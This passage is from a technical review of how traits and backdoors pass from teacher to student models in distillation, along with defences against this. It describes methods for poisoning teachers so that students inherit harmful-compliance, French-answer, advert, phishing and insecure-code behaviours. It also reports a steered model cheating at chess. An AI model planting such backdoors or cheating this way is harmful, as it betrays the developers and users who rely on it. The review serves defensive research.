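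A student trained only on sampled numbers also acquired the backdoor, but its training used 4.5 million sequences. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The experiments differed in too many other ways to conclude that probabilities are 50 times as efficient as text. For example, the text student's teacher got its backdoor from a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, rather than from fine-tuning.

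The number of passes through the data also differed. The students trained on probabilities went through their sequences 16 times, for a total of 1.44 million training examples. The text student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples.

The students also used different forms of LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to them. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions it can change. The students trained on probabilities had rank-8 add-ons in the attention layers only, while the text student had rank-1 add-ons throughout the model. This choice alone can decide the outcome. When Dubiński and colleagues put rank-8 add-ons in all layers of both the teacher and the student, training on probabilities never produced more than 1.0% French answers.

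The last test used a chess game that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A steering vector made a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model try to cheat in nearly every game, and the model won 90.6% of them. Three students trained on the steered model's probabilities over 100,000 number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

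To check whether training on numbers had caused the cheating by damaging the model in some general way, the researchers trained control students on numbers from the original model and from models steered with random vectors of the same strength. None of these groups cheated in more than 7.3% of games. The estimates are rough because each student played only 64 games. The researchers also didn't compare these students with students trained on sampled numbers.

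### Where in the probabilities a trait lies

Dubiński and colleagues deleted every token related to the task before training. Most developers who distil on probabilities wouldn't do this, so a teacher's preference can reach the student more directly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers on documents saying that people love bears most of all. The students continued passages of ordinary text, and the teachers gave their probabilities for the next token at each position. The researchers screened the text for references to bears, but the probabilities still included tokens for bears. These tokens were among the teacher's ten most likely over a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's.

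The preference still passed to the student when the loss covered only the most likely tokens. Transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens per position, and weaker with all 50,304. It fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal names from the ten-token loss. Some transfer remained between copies of the same model, although other bear-related tokens may have remained in the loss. There was almost none from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million.

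This helps explain why research on the same-base condition gives conflicting results. Any student that shares the teacher's vocabulary can learn from a raised probability for "bear", but small shifts among unrelated tokens seem to help mainly students closely related to the teacher. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with full probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3.

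The relationship between the models mattered much more with sampled numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much the typical student in that group increased its preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
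| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance can't explain the results in any row, so a shared base isn't necessary for transfer even with sampled numbers, though it makes the effect far larger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to need long training that made the students worse at predicting text, so a developer might never see transfer that strong in practice.

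A developer can't easily tell in advance which teacher-student pairs are risky. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A teacher's own behaviour doesn't fully predict the risk either. Rewriting the training documents in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference for bears, but less of it passed to the student.

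### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about how training on numbers can change which animal a model favours. Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement, in which a model can't raise the probability of one token without also raising the probabilities of some unrelated ones. In the five-token model described earlier, for example, the logits always satisfy C = A + B, so if A rises by 1 and B stays the same, C must rise by 1 too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and a prompt containing "087" can make a model favour owls. A teacher that favours owls might therefore write "087" more often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favour owls.

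Schrodi and colleagues showed that entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because the preference still passed to students trained only on tokens without such links. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. When they excluded these positions from training, most of the transfer disappeared.

Another possible explanation is logit leakage, the idea that a large sample of a teacher's text reveals its probabilities, so that training on the text is a noisy form of training on logits. Nief and colleagues tested how randomness in the teacher's choice of tokens affects the transfer. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always chose its most likely token, which reveals nothing about the probabilities of the other tokens. The preference for eagles transferred better when the choices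 were more random. Leakage may therefore strengthen the transfer of some traits, but traits can transfer without it.

How much the order of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model. Cloud's and Schrodi's teams both found that shuffling numbers among the teacher's answers removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as a random network, in which similar outputs needn't come from similar inputs, so even a small change to the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues went further and replaced every number with one drawn at random, based only on how often the teacher began its answers with it. In three small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, which the random-network account can't easily explain. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, only 5% to 36% remained.

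These results help locate the signal but don't explain how it becomes a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a steering vector. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with the animal prompt and with a neutral prompt. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, almost no preference passed to the student, even though the prompt was still present. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the preference. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training, and reversing the shift removed over half of the preference.

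Blank's team also tested whether the vector predicts which traits will pass. Across 16 animals, the more a vector affected a Qwen model's answers, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer, with a correlation of 0.75. Four of the vectors had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia models, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly each teacher held the preference. The vector may therefore be a sign of a strong preference rather than a separate cause of transfer.

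Amjith and colleagues' results for cats fit the idea of a single direction. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The students had picked up the teacher's focus on cats but mostly not its attitude to them. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it but in only 3% if their teacher hated it.

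A steering vector doesn't fully account for the skills a student learns. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the random-network task, and it scored an R² of 0.39, about the same as the student's 0.38. They then added 0.5 to every input, which produced values that neither had been trained on. The vector's score fell to 0.11, but the student's fell only to 0.29, so the student had learned something more general. They added the vector at only one layer and one position, and steering at several might match the student more closely.

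Liu and colleagues focus on how the signal builds up during training. For each of the teacher's answers r, they calculate a preference gap,

G(r) = log P(r | animal prompt) − average of log P(r | neutral prompts)

If the teacher wrote the answers with the animal prompt, the average gap equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution with that prompt and its distributions with the neutral prompts. KL divergence can't be negative, so the data as a whole favours the trait even though many individual answers don't.

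A single answer has little effect. The correlation between an answer's gap and the change it caused in one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the total change was between 0.77 and 0.85. Some of this increase must come from averaging, which removes noise, but it also fits the idea that many small effects add up. Kitkana and Arora saw the same pattern with digits.

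This account, called trait-direction drift, is compatible with the steering-vector account. In both, the student moves in one direction, which Liu and colleagues measure in its log probabilities and Blank and colleagues measure in its activations. Neither account fully explains why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. In five of six pairings of different models, the selected owl data had a larger average gap for the student than data from the student's own base model did, but the student picked up the owl preference less strongly.

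Researchers also disagree about the conditions for transfer. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of LoRA, because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt but in 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues, however, observed transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had found plain gradient descent ineffective, so the learning rate may matter more than the method.

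### Defences during training

The experiments above already filter out visible references to the trait, so most proposed defences change how the student learns. Liu and colleagues' method, corridor regularisation, requires the developer to name the trait in advance. The developer prepares a fixed set of questions and answers and combines the student's log probabilities for them into one number that tracks the trait. Training is unchanged while this number stays within an allowed range. Outside the range, the method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the excess. For example, if the limit is 0.2 and the student has drifted by 0.5, the penalty is proportional to 0.3², or 0.09.

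With this method, the share of malicious answers from the Qwen student fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, and the share of answers naming an owl fell from 30.7% to 1.7%. The student's accuracy on the number task barely changed. For a Llama student, the share naming an owl fell from 17.8% to 0.6%, and task accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. A general KL penalty for departing from the original model lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it suppressed malicious answers equally well. The corridor can't protect against a trait nobody thought of, and Liu and colleagues say that traits may also escape it during longer training or through deliberate evasion.

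In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (September 2026) tested a KL penalty that changes over time. Their method, liminal training, keeps the student close to the original model for the first of three passes through the data, then reduces the penalty to zero. It doesn't require knowledge of the trait. When students trained on number sequences, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 0.2 percentage points with this method and 3.0 without it. The table shows the results for students trained on written solutions to school mathematics problems. All figures are changes from the original model in percentage points.

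| Student | Animal, ordinary training | Animal, liminal training | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +1.07 | +0.03 | +28.7 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +1.03 | −0.11 | +14.9 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.32 | −0.14 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.86 | +0.32 | +34.8 | +27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +13.32 | +4.14 | +23.9 | +25.4 |

Only the Gemma student acquired a strong preference, and almost a third of it remained after liminal training. The Llama student lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics. Even so, liminal training was more consistent than rephrasing the prompts in the training data or freezing some of the model's layers. The penalty worked best early in training and less well when applied only at the end.

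These experiments used the teacher's text. Kitkana and Arora applied liminal training to their digit classifier, which learns from the teacher's logits. Its accuracy on digits fell only from 55% to 49%. The penalty slowed the transfer, but the student caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the overlap between the two gradients stopped the transfer, but a developer needs examples of the trait to do this.

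Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find a trait that nobody has named. In their method, STIFLE, the developer trains separate copies of the base model on several datasets, each from the same teacher but on a different task, and records how each copy's weights change. A trait should change all the copies by about the same amount, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1, where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets.

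When the trait and the skill vary independently, this divides the average change in each by the variance of that change. Suppose three datasets move a model by 0.95, 1.10 and 0.95 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of the skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1, but its variance is 10.67 and the trait's is 0.005. Dividing gives 0.47 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

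Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names and summaries of news stories. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted part of it from the student's weight changes. This removed the preference for an animal and largely preserved performance on the task.

Subtracting five to eight times as much instead made the model start mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could therefore discover a trait without knowing what to test for. The model was no longer much use for its original task, so subtraction at this strength is suited to detecting traits but not to removing them.

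STIFLE returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also requires access to the student's weights and several varied datasets from one teacher. The researchers tested only animal preferences produced by a constant system prompt, using rank-8 LoRA on a single model. They didn't test traits that depend on a trigger, such as the backdoor that makes a student answer in French after a female name. Such a trait might not affect every dataset equally, and a developer who amplified it might see nothing unusual unless the prompt contained the trigger.

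## Teachers poisoned to infect their students

An attacker can also plant a trait in a teacher on purpose. Suppose a team downloads a capable model from a public site and distils it into a smaller one, using only data it has checked. The attacker who uploaded the model controlled its training but takes no part in the distillation. If the attack succeeds, the student inherits a backdoor that might make it misclassify an image or answer a dangerous request when its trigger appears. Backdoors can pass through unrelated number sequences, as described earlier, but here the student trains on ordinary data for its own task.

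Researchers judge these attacks by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attacker needs a high success rate and also high clean accuracy, because few teams would distil from a teacher that performs badly.

### Why most backdoors disappear in distillation

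A student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the student's training inputs. A well-separated backdoor has no effect on inputs without the trigger, so a poisoned teacher gives nearly the same probabilities on clean data as an unpoisoned one, and the student can't learn the backdoor from them.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six earlier backdoors in Llama 2 models, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each model's logits into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of harmful requests, and the students to between 0.7% and 5.7%. Some teachers had weak backdoors and so had little to pass on, but even the student of the 93.3% teacher gave harmful answers to only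 2.0% of requests. The trigger words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Attackers usually choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, which also makes the backdoor less likely to spread to students.

A backdoor can survive distillation on clean data if the data already contain the trigger or parts of it. *INK* (2023) uses features that occur naturally in images as the trigger, so the teacher acts as a "poisoned labeler" that mislabels some of the student's clean images in the way the attacker wants. Attack success rates on the students were similar to the teacher's or higher. De Muri's team used a similar approach for language models, with a trigger made of ordinary words. They removed all the instructions containing any of these words from the clean data, then gradually put them back. The more instructions they restored, the more strongly the backdoor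 transferred to the student.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) goes further and claims that transfer succeeds only when the trigger occurs naturally in the distillation data. An experiment in *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) suggests that this claim is too strong. Its trigger was a small white square added to an image, which had almost no effect on an unpoisoned teacher. The trigger still worked 75.3% of the time on students trained on clean images and the poisoned teacher's probabilities.

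Wang and Zhao attribute the students' backdoor to small changes in the teacher's outputs on clean images. When the backdoor stayed separate from the teacher's normal classification, the trigger worked every time on the teacher but less than 5% of the time on its students. When the two became entangled, the teacher's probabilities on clean images contained traces of the backdoor, and the students learned it from these.

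### From a known student to an unknown one

In 2021, Yunjie Ge and colleagues introduced the anti-distillation backdoor attack, or ADBA, for image classifiers. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts the trigger until it works on both. De Muri and colleagues point out that this assumes the attacker knows exactly which dataset the real student will train on.

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to text classifiers built on language models. Its attack, ATBA, assumes that the victim uses the same data and general type of model as the attacker. On five tasks, including sentiment analysis and fake-news detection, the attack's success rate on teachers was between 98% and 100%. The paper reports that 70% to 99% carried over to students, but 6 of the 45 student results in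 its table are below 70%, the lowest being 60.0%. The attack reduced accuracy very little. On product reviews, the teacher lost 0.12 percentage points and one of the students lost 0.38.

The attack by De Muri and colleagues requires the attacker only to guess which public datasets the victim might use. They poisoned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher and distilled it into a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 student. When the attacker had prepared for Alpaca and distillation also used Alpaca, the student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. On two datasets that the attacker hadn't prepared for, the rates were 7.8% and 8.9%. Students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, so these two lower rates aren't evidence of transfer. Preparing for all three datasets raised the rates on the other two to 59.9% and 36.9% but lowered the rate on Alpaca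 to 16.9%.

The researchers also planted a backdoor that made the model answer in French, because this behavior is easier to tell apart from a general loss of safety. The trigger worked on a Llama 2 teacher 89.8% of the time, on a Llama 2 student 62.8% and on a Mistral student 68.6%. This kind of backdoor can therefore pass to a student with a different base model, unlike most traits learned subliminally from sampled numbers.

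BackWeak requires the least knowledge. The attacker doesn't know the student's architecture, the distillation loss, its settings or the victim's data, and assumes only that the data resemble the attacker's own. Wang and Zhao compared it with ADBA on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes. The table shows results for three students trained on the teacher's probabilities and the correct labels. The figures in brackets are the same models' accuracies without tampering.

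| Attack and dataset | Teacher's attack success | Teacher's clean accuracy | Students' attack success | Students' clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 73.8% (90.6%) | 91.6–95.6% | 80.3–80.7% (90.3–91.2%) |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | Over 99.9% | 88.0% (90.6%) | 93.1–99.2% | 89.8–90.6% (90.3–91.2%) |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 90.1% | 27.3% (74.1%) | 53.8–62.0% | 51.7–54.4% (75.2–76.6%) |
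| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | Over 99.9% | 71.7% (74.1%) | 69.7–81.4% | 74.5–75.8% (75.2–76.6%) |

The comparison may be unfair to ADBA. Its code isn't public, so Wang and Zhao rebuilt it themselves, and they limited its trigger to fainter changes than its inventors had tested. But they also found a problem with ADBA that doesn't depend on the comparison. On CIFAR-10, adding its trigger to images made an untampered teacher assign 94.4% of them to the attacker's class, and untampered students at least 95%. The trigger worked as a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a classifier mislabel almost any image, so the poisoned teacher contributed little. With BackWeak's trigger, untampered models assigned only 2% to 6% of images to the attacker's class, so its success came from the backdoor.

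The evidence from ATBA has a similar weakness. Cheng and colleagues report that their trigger still works when the teacher is clean, and they choose its words from texts in the attacker's target class. Part of the attack's success therefore comes from the ordinary fragility of text classifiers, which using a clean teacher wouldn't fix.

### Planting a bias without a trigger

An attacker may not need to control the teacher to poison it. Companies often buy the examples they use to train models to follow instructions, and many of the contractors who write them work with little supervision. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can add a few examples to this data but knows nothing about the teacher's or student's architecture. The planted behaviour has no trigger, so ordinary users see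 it.

In the main experiments, the poisoned examples contained correct answers to the requested task, with an added advert for a fictitious company, Gibble. The teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on 10,000 examples. The student, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then trained on the teacher's written answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks.

The researchers tested two versions of the attack. For a targeted bias, they poisoned 25 examples (0.25% of the teacher's data), all from one of the student's tasks, summarising product reviews. For an untargeted bias, they poisoned 50 examples (0.5%) from a mixture of tasks. The table shows the share of answers that contained an advert and how much it varied over three runs.

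| Bias and task | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, on the chosen task | 69.4% (±9.8) | 76.9% (±7.2) |
| Targeted, on other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted, on the student's training tasks | 69.2% (±5.2) | 73.6% (±4.0) |
| Untargeted, on new tasks | 5.6% (±2.8) | 33.4% (±6.1) |

Models trained without the poisoned examples never wrote these adverts. In one test with a Qwen teacher and a Gemma student, the rate of adverts on new tasks rose from 1.6% in the teacher to 46.8% in the student. Five other biases became more common in the student, including phishing links, meat dishes added to recipe summaries, and insecure code for generating passwords. For some of these tests, the researchers trained all the weights of models from different families, so neither LoRA nor a shared base model can explain the effect.

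The rate probably increases because the teacher produces a larger share of poisoned examples than it was trained on. It learned the targeted bias from 25 of its 10,000 examples (0.25%), but at a rate of 69.4% it would put adverts in about 350 of the 500 review summaries it wrote for the student, or 7% of the student's training data. With the untargeted bias, more than two-thirds of the student's training answers would contain an advert, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's examples. Training on so many answers with adverts could plausibly lead the student to add them to new tasks as well.

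Chaudhari and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position, with their probabilities, instead of on text alone. On the targeted task, this raised the share of answers with adverts by 4.2% (presumably percentage points). With the untargeted bias, the share rose from 70.4% to 72.2% on the student's training tasks but fell from 36.6% to 32.8% on new tasks. The researchers conclude that logits probably transfer the bias more effectively.

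A gap of 4.2 points doesn't show that the logits had an effect. Each rate comes from 500 test prompts. If the true rate is about 70% for both students, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.9 points. Chance would then produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, even before counting variation between training runs. Changing how the student picked its tokens moved its rate on the targeted task between 62.0% and 70.6%, a wider range than the supposed effect of the logits.

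The result doesn't show that logits are harmless, because the adverts were already in the text and the probabilities could add little. The probabilities should matter more when the teacher's answers look normal, as a backdoored teacher's answers do on clean data.

### Testing and repairing the teacher

Standard benchmarks don't detect most of these attacks. The biased models scored about as well as clean ones on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The BackWeak teachers lost only two to three points of accuracy, a drop that a team couldn't notice without an untampered copy to compare against.

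The team can find a visible bias by reading the teacher's responses to the team's own prompts. Testing similar prompts may not be enough, because the teacher with the targeted bias added no adverts when it summarised film reviews or performed other product-related tasks. But the distillation data would contain hundreds of adverts, and a person reading 50 of the product summaries would almost certainly notice them.

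Automatic filters did much worse than this in the tests by Chaudhari and colleagues. The filters screened the poisoned examples before the teacher trained on them, but a distilling team could run the same filters on the teacher's answers. A perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural text, scored the poisoned examples as more natural than the clean ones (a perplexity of 7.8 compared with 14.1). Detectors of toxic or demeaning language flagged almost nothing. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that rated answers for bias gave poisoned and clean examples similar scores. The researchers suggest writing rules for each task, such as forbidding a review summary to recommend another product, and having a model enforce them. They didn't test this, but such a rule would cover the adverts even if nobody knew the brand.

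Backdoors are harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Wang and Zhao tried SCALE-UP, a detector that brightens an image step by step and flags it if the model's confidence stays unusually stable. With BackWeak, confidence fell at about the same rate for triggered and clean images, so the detector couldn't distinguish them.

Even testing the teacher with the right trigger can miss a backdoor. SCAR, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, aims to keep a backdoor inactive in the teacher but active in its students. Wang and Zhao built a simplified version in which the trigger worked on the teacher 1.5% of the time and on its students 84% to 88% of the time. The trigger was another strong adversarial perturbation that also fooled clean models. Training had made the teacher resistant to it, but distillation didn't pass that resistance on to the students. The attack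 failed with BackWeak's weaker trigger. A team could therefore test its student for vulnerability to adversarial perturbations in general, even if the teacher appears to resist them.

Repairing the teacher worked better than inspecting it. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small clean dataset, then trains the original to match the copy's internal attention maps. It reduced attack success on one BackWeak teacher from nearly 100% to 5.8%, and on that teacher's student from 97.5% to 3.3%. The teacher's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 70.7%, but the student's fell only from 89.8% to 85.7%, probably because the student also learned from correct labels. NAD requires the teacher's weights, so a team with only API access can't use it. It also wouldn't remove a weakness that clean models share, such as the one ADBA exploits.

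Comparing two teachers from independent sources doesn't require their weights. If one keeps recommending a company and the other never does, the difference shows up in their answers. Their token probabilities could reveal the difference even when the first teacher doesn't write the recommendation. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the company's name was often among the poisoned teacher's 64 most likely tokens but was never a likely choice for the clean teacher.

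A BackWeak backdoor would be harder to find this way, because unpoisoned teachers also give different outputs for individual images. If Wang and Zhao's explanation is right, a comparison over thousands of clean images might show that one teacher consistently gives a particular class too much probability. They didn't test this, and a team trying it would need to know how much unpoisoned teachers usually differ. The comparison could also miss the backdoor if both teachers were fine-tuned from the same poisoned model, because their outputs might be similar.

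### Giving the teacher less influence

The attack's success depends heavily on distillation settings such as α, the weight on the teacher's probabilities. When Wang and Zhao trained students at a temperature of 5, attack success was 97.4% with α = 0.5, 86.1% with α = 0.3 and 18.5% with α = 0.1. The student with α = 0.1 was also slightly more accurate than the one with α = 0.5 (90.1% compared with 89.8%). Averaging a poisoned teacher with a clean one would roughly halve the poisoned teacher's influence, which on these figures might leave much of the backdoor intact.

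Temperature had a similar effect. With α = 0.5, attack success was 96.0% at T = 3 but 21.1% at T = 1. The four-output example from the first section shows why. Suppose tampering raises the last logit, for the attacker's class, from 0 to 0.5 on an ordinary image. The probability of that class then rises by 0.010 at T = 1 and by 0.014 at T = 5. With the T² correction, the gradient on each student logit is T(q_i − p_i), so the gradient for the attacker's class changes by 0.010 at T = 1 and 0.072 at T = 5. The high temperatures that help a student learn from small probabilities also help it learn the backdoor. The temperature result is better evidence that logits matter than the 4.2% rise in adverts.

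A low temperature or a low weight reduces the risk with little loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where every image has a correct label. A team that distils because it lacks labels can't rely on these settings in the same way. Neither setting reduced the attack's success rate to the 3.7% that the trigger achieved on a clean student.

Training on fewer logits isn't a reliable substitute. Discarding low-ranked outputs should weaken a backdoor that lies mainly in small probabilities, but the planted class or token may be among the top few. The preference for bears described earlier passed most strongly through such top-ranked tokens. Discarding all the probabilities doesn't stop a visible bias either, since the students that learned to write adverts had mostly trained on text.

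### Testing the student and tracing the model

Testing the student can reveal damage that was absent from the teacher. In one experiment by De Muri and colleagues, a Qwen teacher answered only 4.3% of harmful requests without the trigger, but its student answered 45.3%, so an ordinary safety test of the student would have detected the damage. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered about 21% with or without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training without acquiring a working backdoor.

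Testing a student without the trigger can't prove whether its teacher was poisoned. Distilling from a clean teacher on mathematics problems also produced a student that answered about 20% of harmful requests, and a backdoored student can show little sign of the backdoor without the trigger. One Llama 2 student answered 5.1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 25.3% with it, and the students with the French backdoor answered in French at most 3.3% of the time without it. STIFLE, the detection method from the previous section, has not been tested on backdoors like these.

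Cheng and colleagues suggest two further measures, scanning the model for backdoors before release and filtering unusual words out of its inputs. They didn't test either against ATBA. A word filter might miss the triggers that De Muri and colleagues use, because those are ordinary words.

Checking where a teacher came from can rule out some attackers. A checksum shows whether a downloaded file matches the one its developer published, so it would expose a poisoned copy uploaded under the developer's name. A signature based only on the model's last layer is less reliable, because BackWeak leaves that layer unchanged. Neither check helps if the developer is honest but bought poisoned training data, as in the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues.

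The distillation data need the same scrutiny as the teacher. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on students of a clean teacher. The attacker adds altered images that contain a trigger and that the teacher assigns to the attacker's target class. The student learns to associate the trigger with that class. The attack still worked when only 10% of the data were poisoned.

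## Altering a teacher's logits to mislead students

To defend against copying, a model's owner can also harm student models by keeping the teacher's top choice correct and making its other scores misleading. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers and later with language models.

### The Nasty Teacher

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, built an image classifier of this kind and called it a "Nasty Teacher". They first train an ordinary classifier and freeze it. A second network with the same architecture then learns to minimise

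L = CE(p, y) − ω·τ²·KL(p_τ ‖ r_τ)

Here p and r are the probabilities from the new network and the frozen classifier, respectively, and y is the correct label. The subscript τ marks probabilities softened at temperature τ. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards correct answers. The second has a minus sign, so training pushes the two networks to disagree. The weight ω is between 0.004 and 0.01, which keeps the second term from overwhelming the first.

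The new network can satisfy both terms by keeping the correct class on top and changing the scores of the wrong classes. The Nasty Teacher's softened output has several peaks, where an ordinary classifier's has one, so a single picture might get high scores for both "bird" and "dog". A student trained on these scores learns false resemblances between classes.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 teacher's accuracy barely changed, from 77.44% to 77.42%. A small ShuffleNetV2 student reached 71.2% with labels alone, 74.2% with an ordinary teacher and 64.5% with the Nasty Teacher. Another small student, MobileNetV2, fell from 69.1% with labels alone to 3.5% with the Nasty Teacher, little better than guessing among 100 classes. Larger students lost less. In Ma and colleagues' tables, a ResNeXt-29 teacher lost 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of images, although they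 say the teacher's accuracy drops by less than 1%.

The experiments also tested whether a copier could avoid the harm by changing the distillation settings. The Nasty Teacher harmed students at every student temperature tested from 1 to 20, and generally did more harm at higher temperatures. Giving the teacher's probabilities less weight helped the student, but also reduced what it could learn from any teacher.

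One result hinted at a weakness in the Nasty Teacher. Its last hidden layer separated the classes about as well as an ordinary network's did, even though the logits had shifted a lot. Training had mainly changed the final layer, so the network still contained the knowledge that its outputs obscured.

### Two attacks on the Nasty Teacher

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways around the defence. The first, high-temperature composition (HTC), softens the teacher's outputs at a temperature (T) of 50 or more and mixes the result with the correct label. Suppose a Nasty Teacher gives four classes logits of 10, 9, 0 and 0, where the 9 is a false peak. At T = 4, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.04. At T = 50, they are 0.28, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.23, and an equal mixture with the correct label gives 0.64, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.11. The false peak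 falls from almost ten times the probability of each other wrong class at T = 4 to only 1.2 times after HTC.

The second attack, a sequence of contrastive models (SCM), uses the defence's own loss. The copier trains a new network to classify correctly while producing outputs that differ from the Nasty Teacher's, then another whose outputs differ from the first network's, and so on. Each network has false peaks in different places, so averaging their outputs weakens the peaks and keeps the similarities between classes that the networks share. With a ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-100, the average had a KL divergence of 5.8 from the undefended teacher, compared with 14.6 for the Nasty Teacher.

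The table shows the students' accuracies with ResNet-18 teachers.

| Dataset and student | Labels only | Ordinary teacher | Nasty Teacher | HTC | SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 31.7% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 68.9% | 72.8% | 3.2% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 71.4% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 55.7% | 61.0% | 0.9% | 56.3% | 61.0% |
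| Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 60.3% | 63.5% | 23.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Both attacks undo the damage, and SCM sometimes matches or beats an ordinary teacher. Ma and colleagues tested temperatures only up to 20, where the harm was near its greatest, so they missed the settings at which it disappears.

It is less clear how much knowledge the attacks recover. The HTC targets in the example are almost even across the wrong classes, as in label smoothing, which often improves a classifier without any teacher. Jandial and colleagues compared their students only with students trained on plain labels. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and Yang, 2025) used label smoothing as the baseline. Against Nasty Teachers, HTC beat that baseline in only one of six teacher-student pairs. The best of seven attacks beat it in all six, but by only 0.09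 to 1.5 percentage points. The Nasty Teacher therefore leaks some knowledge, though much less than a recovery from 3% to 71% suggests.

SCM also requires the copier to have labelled data and train several networks, each about as accurate as the teacher, and someone who can do that has little reason to copy the teacher.

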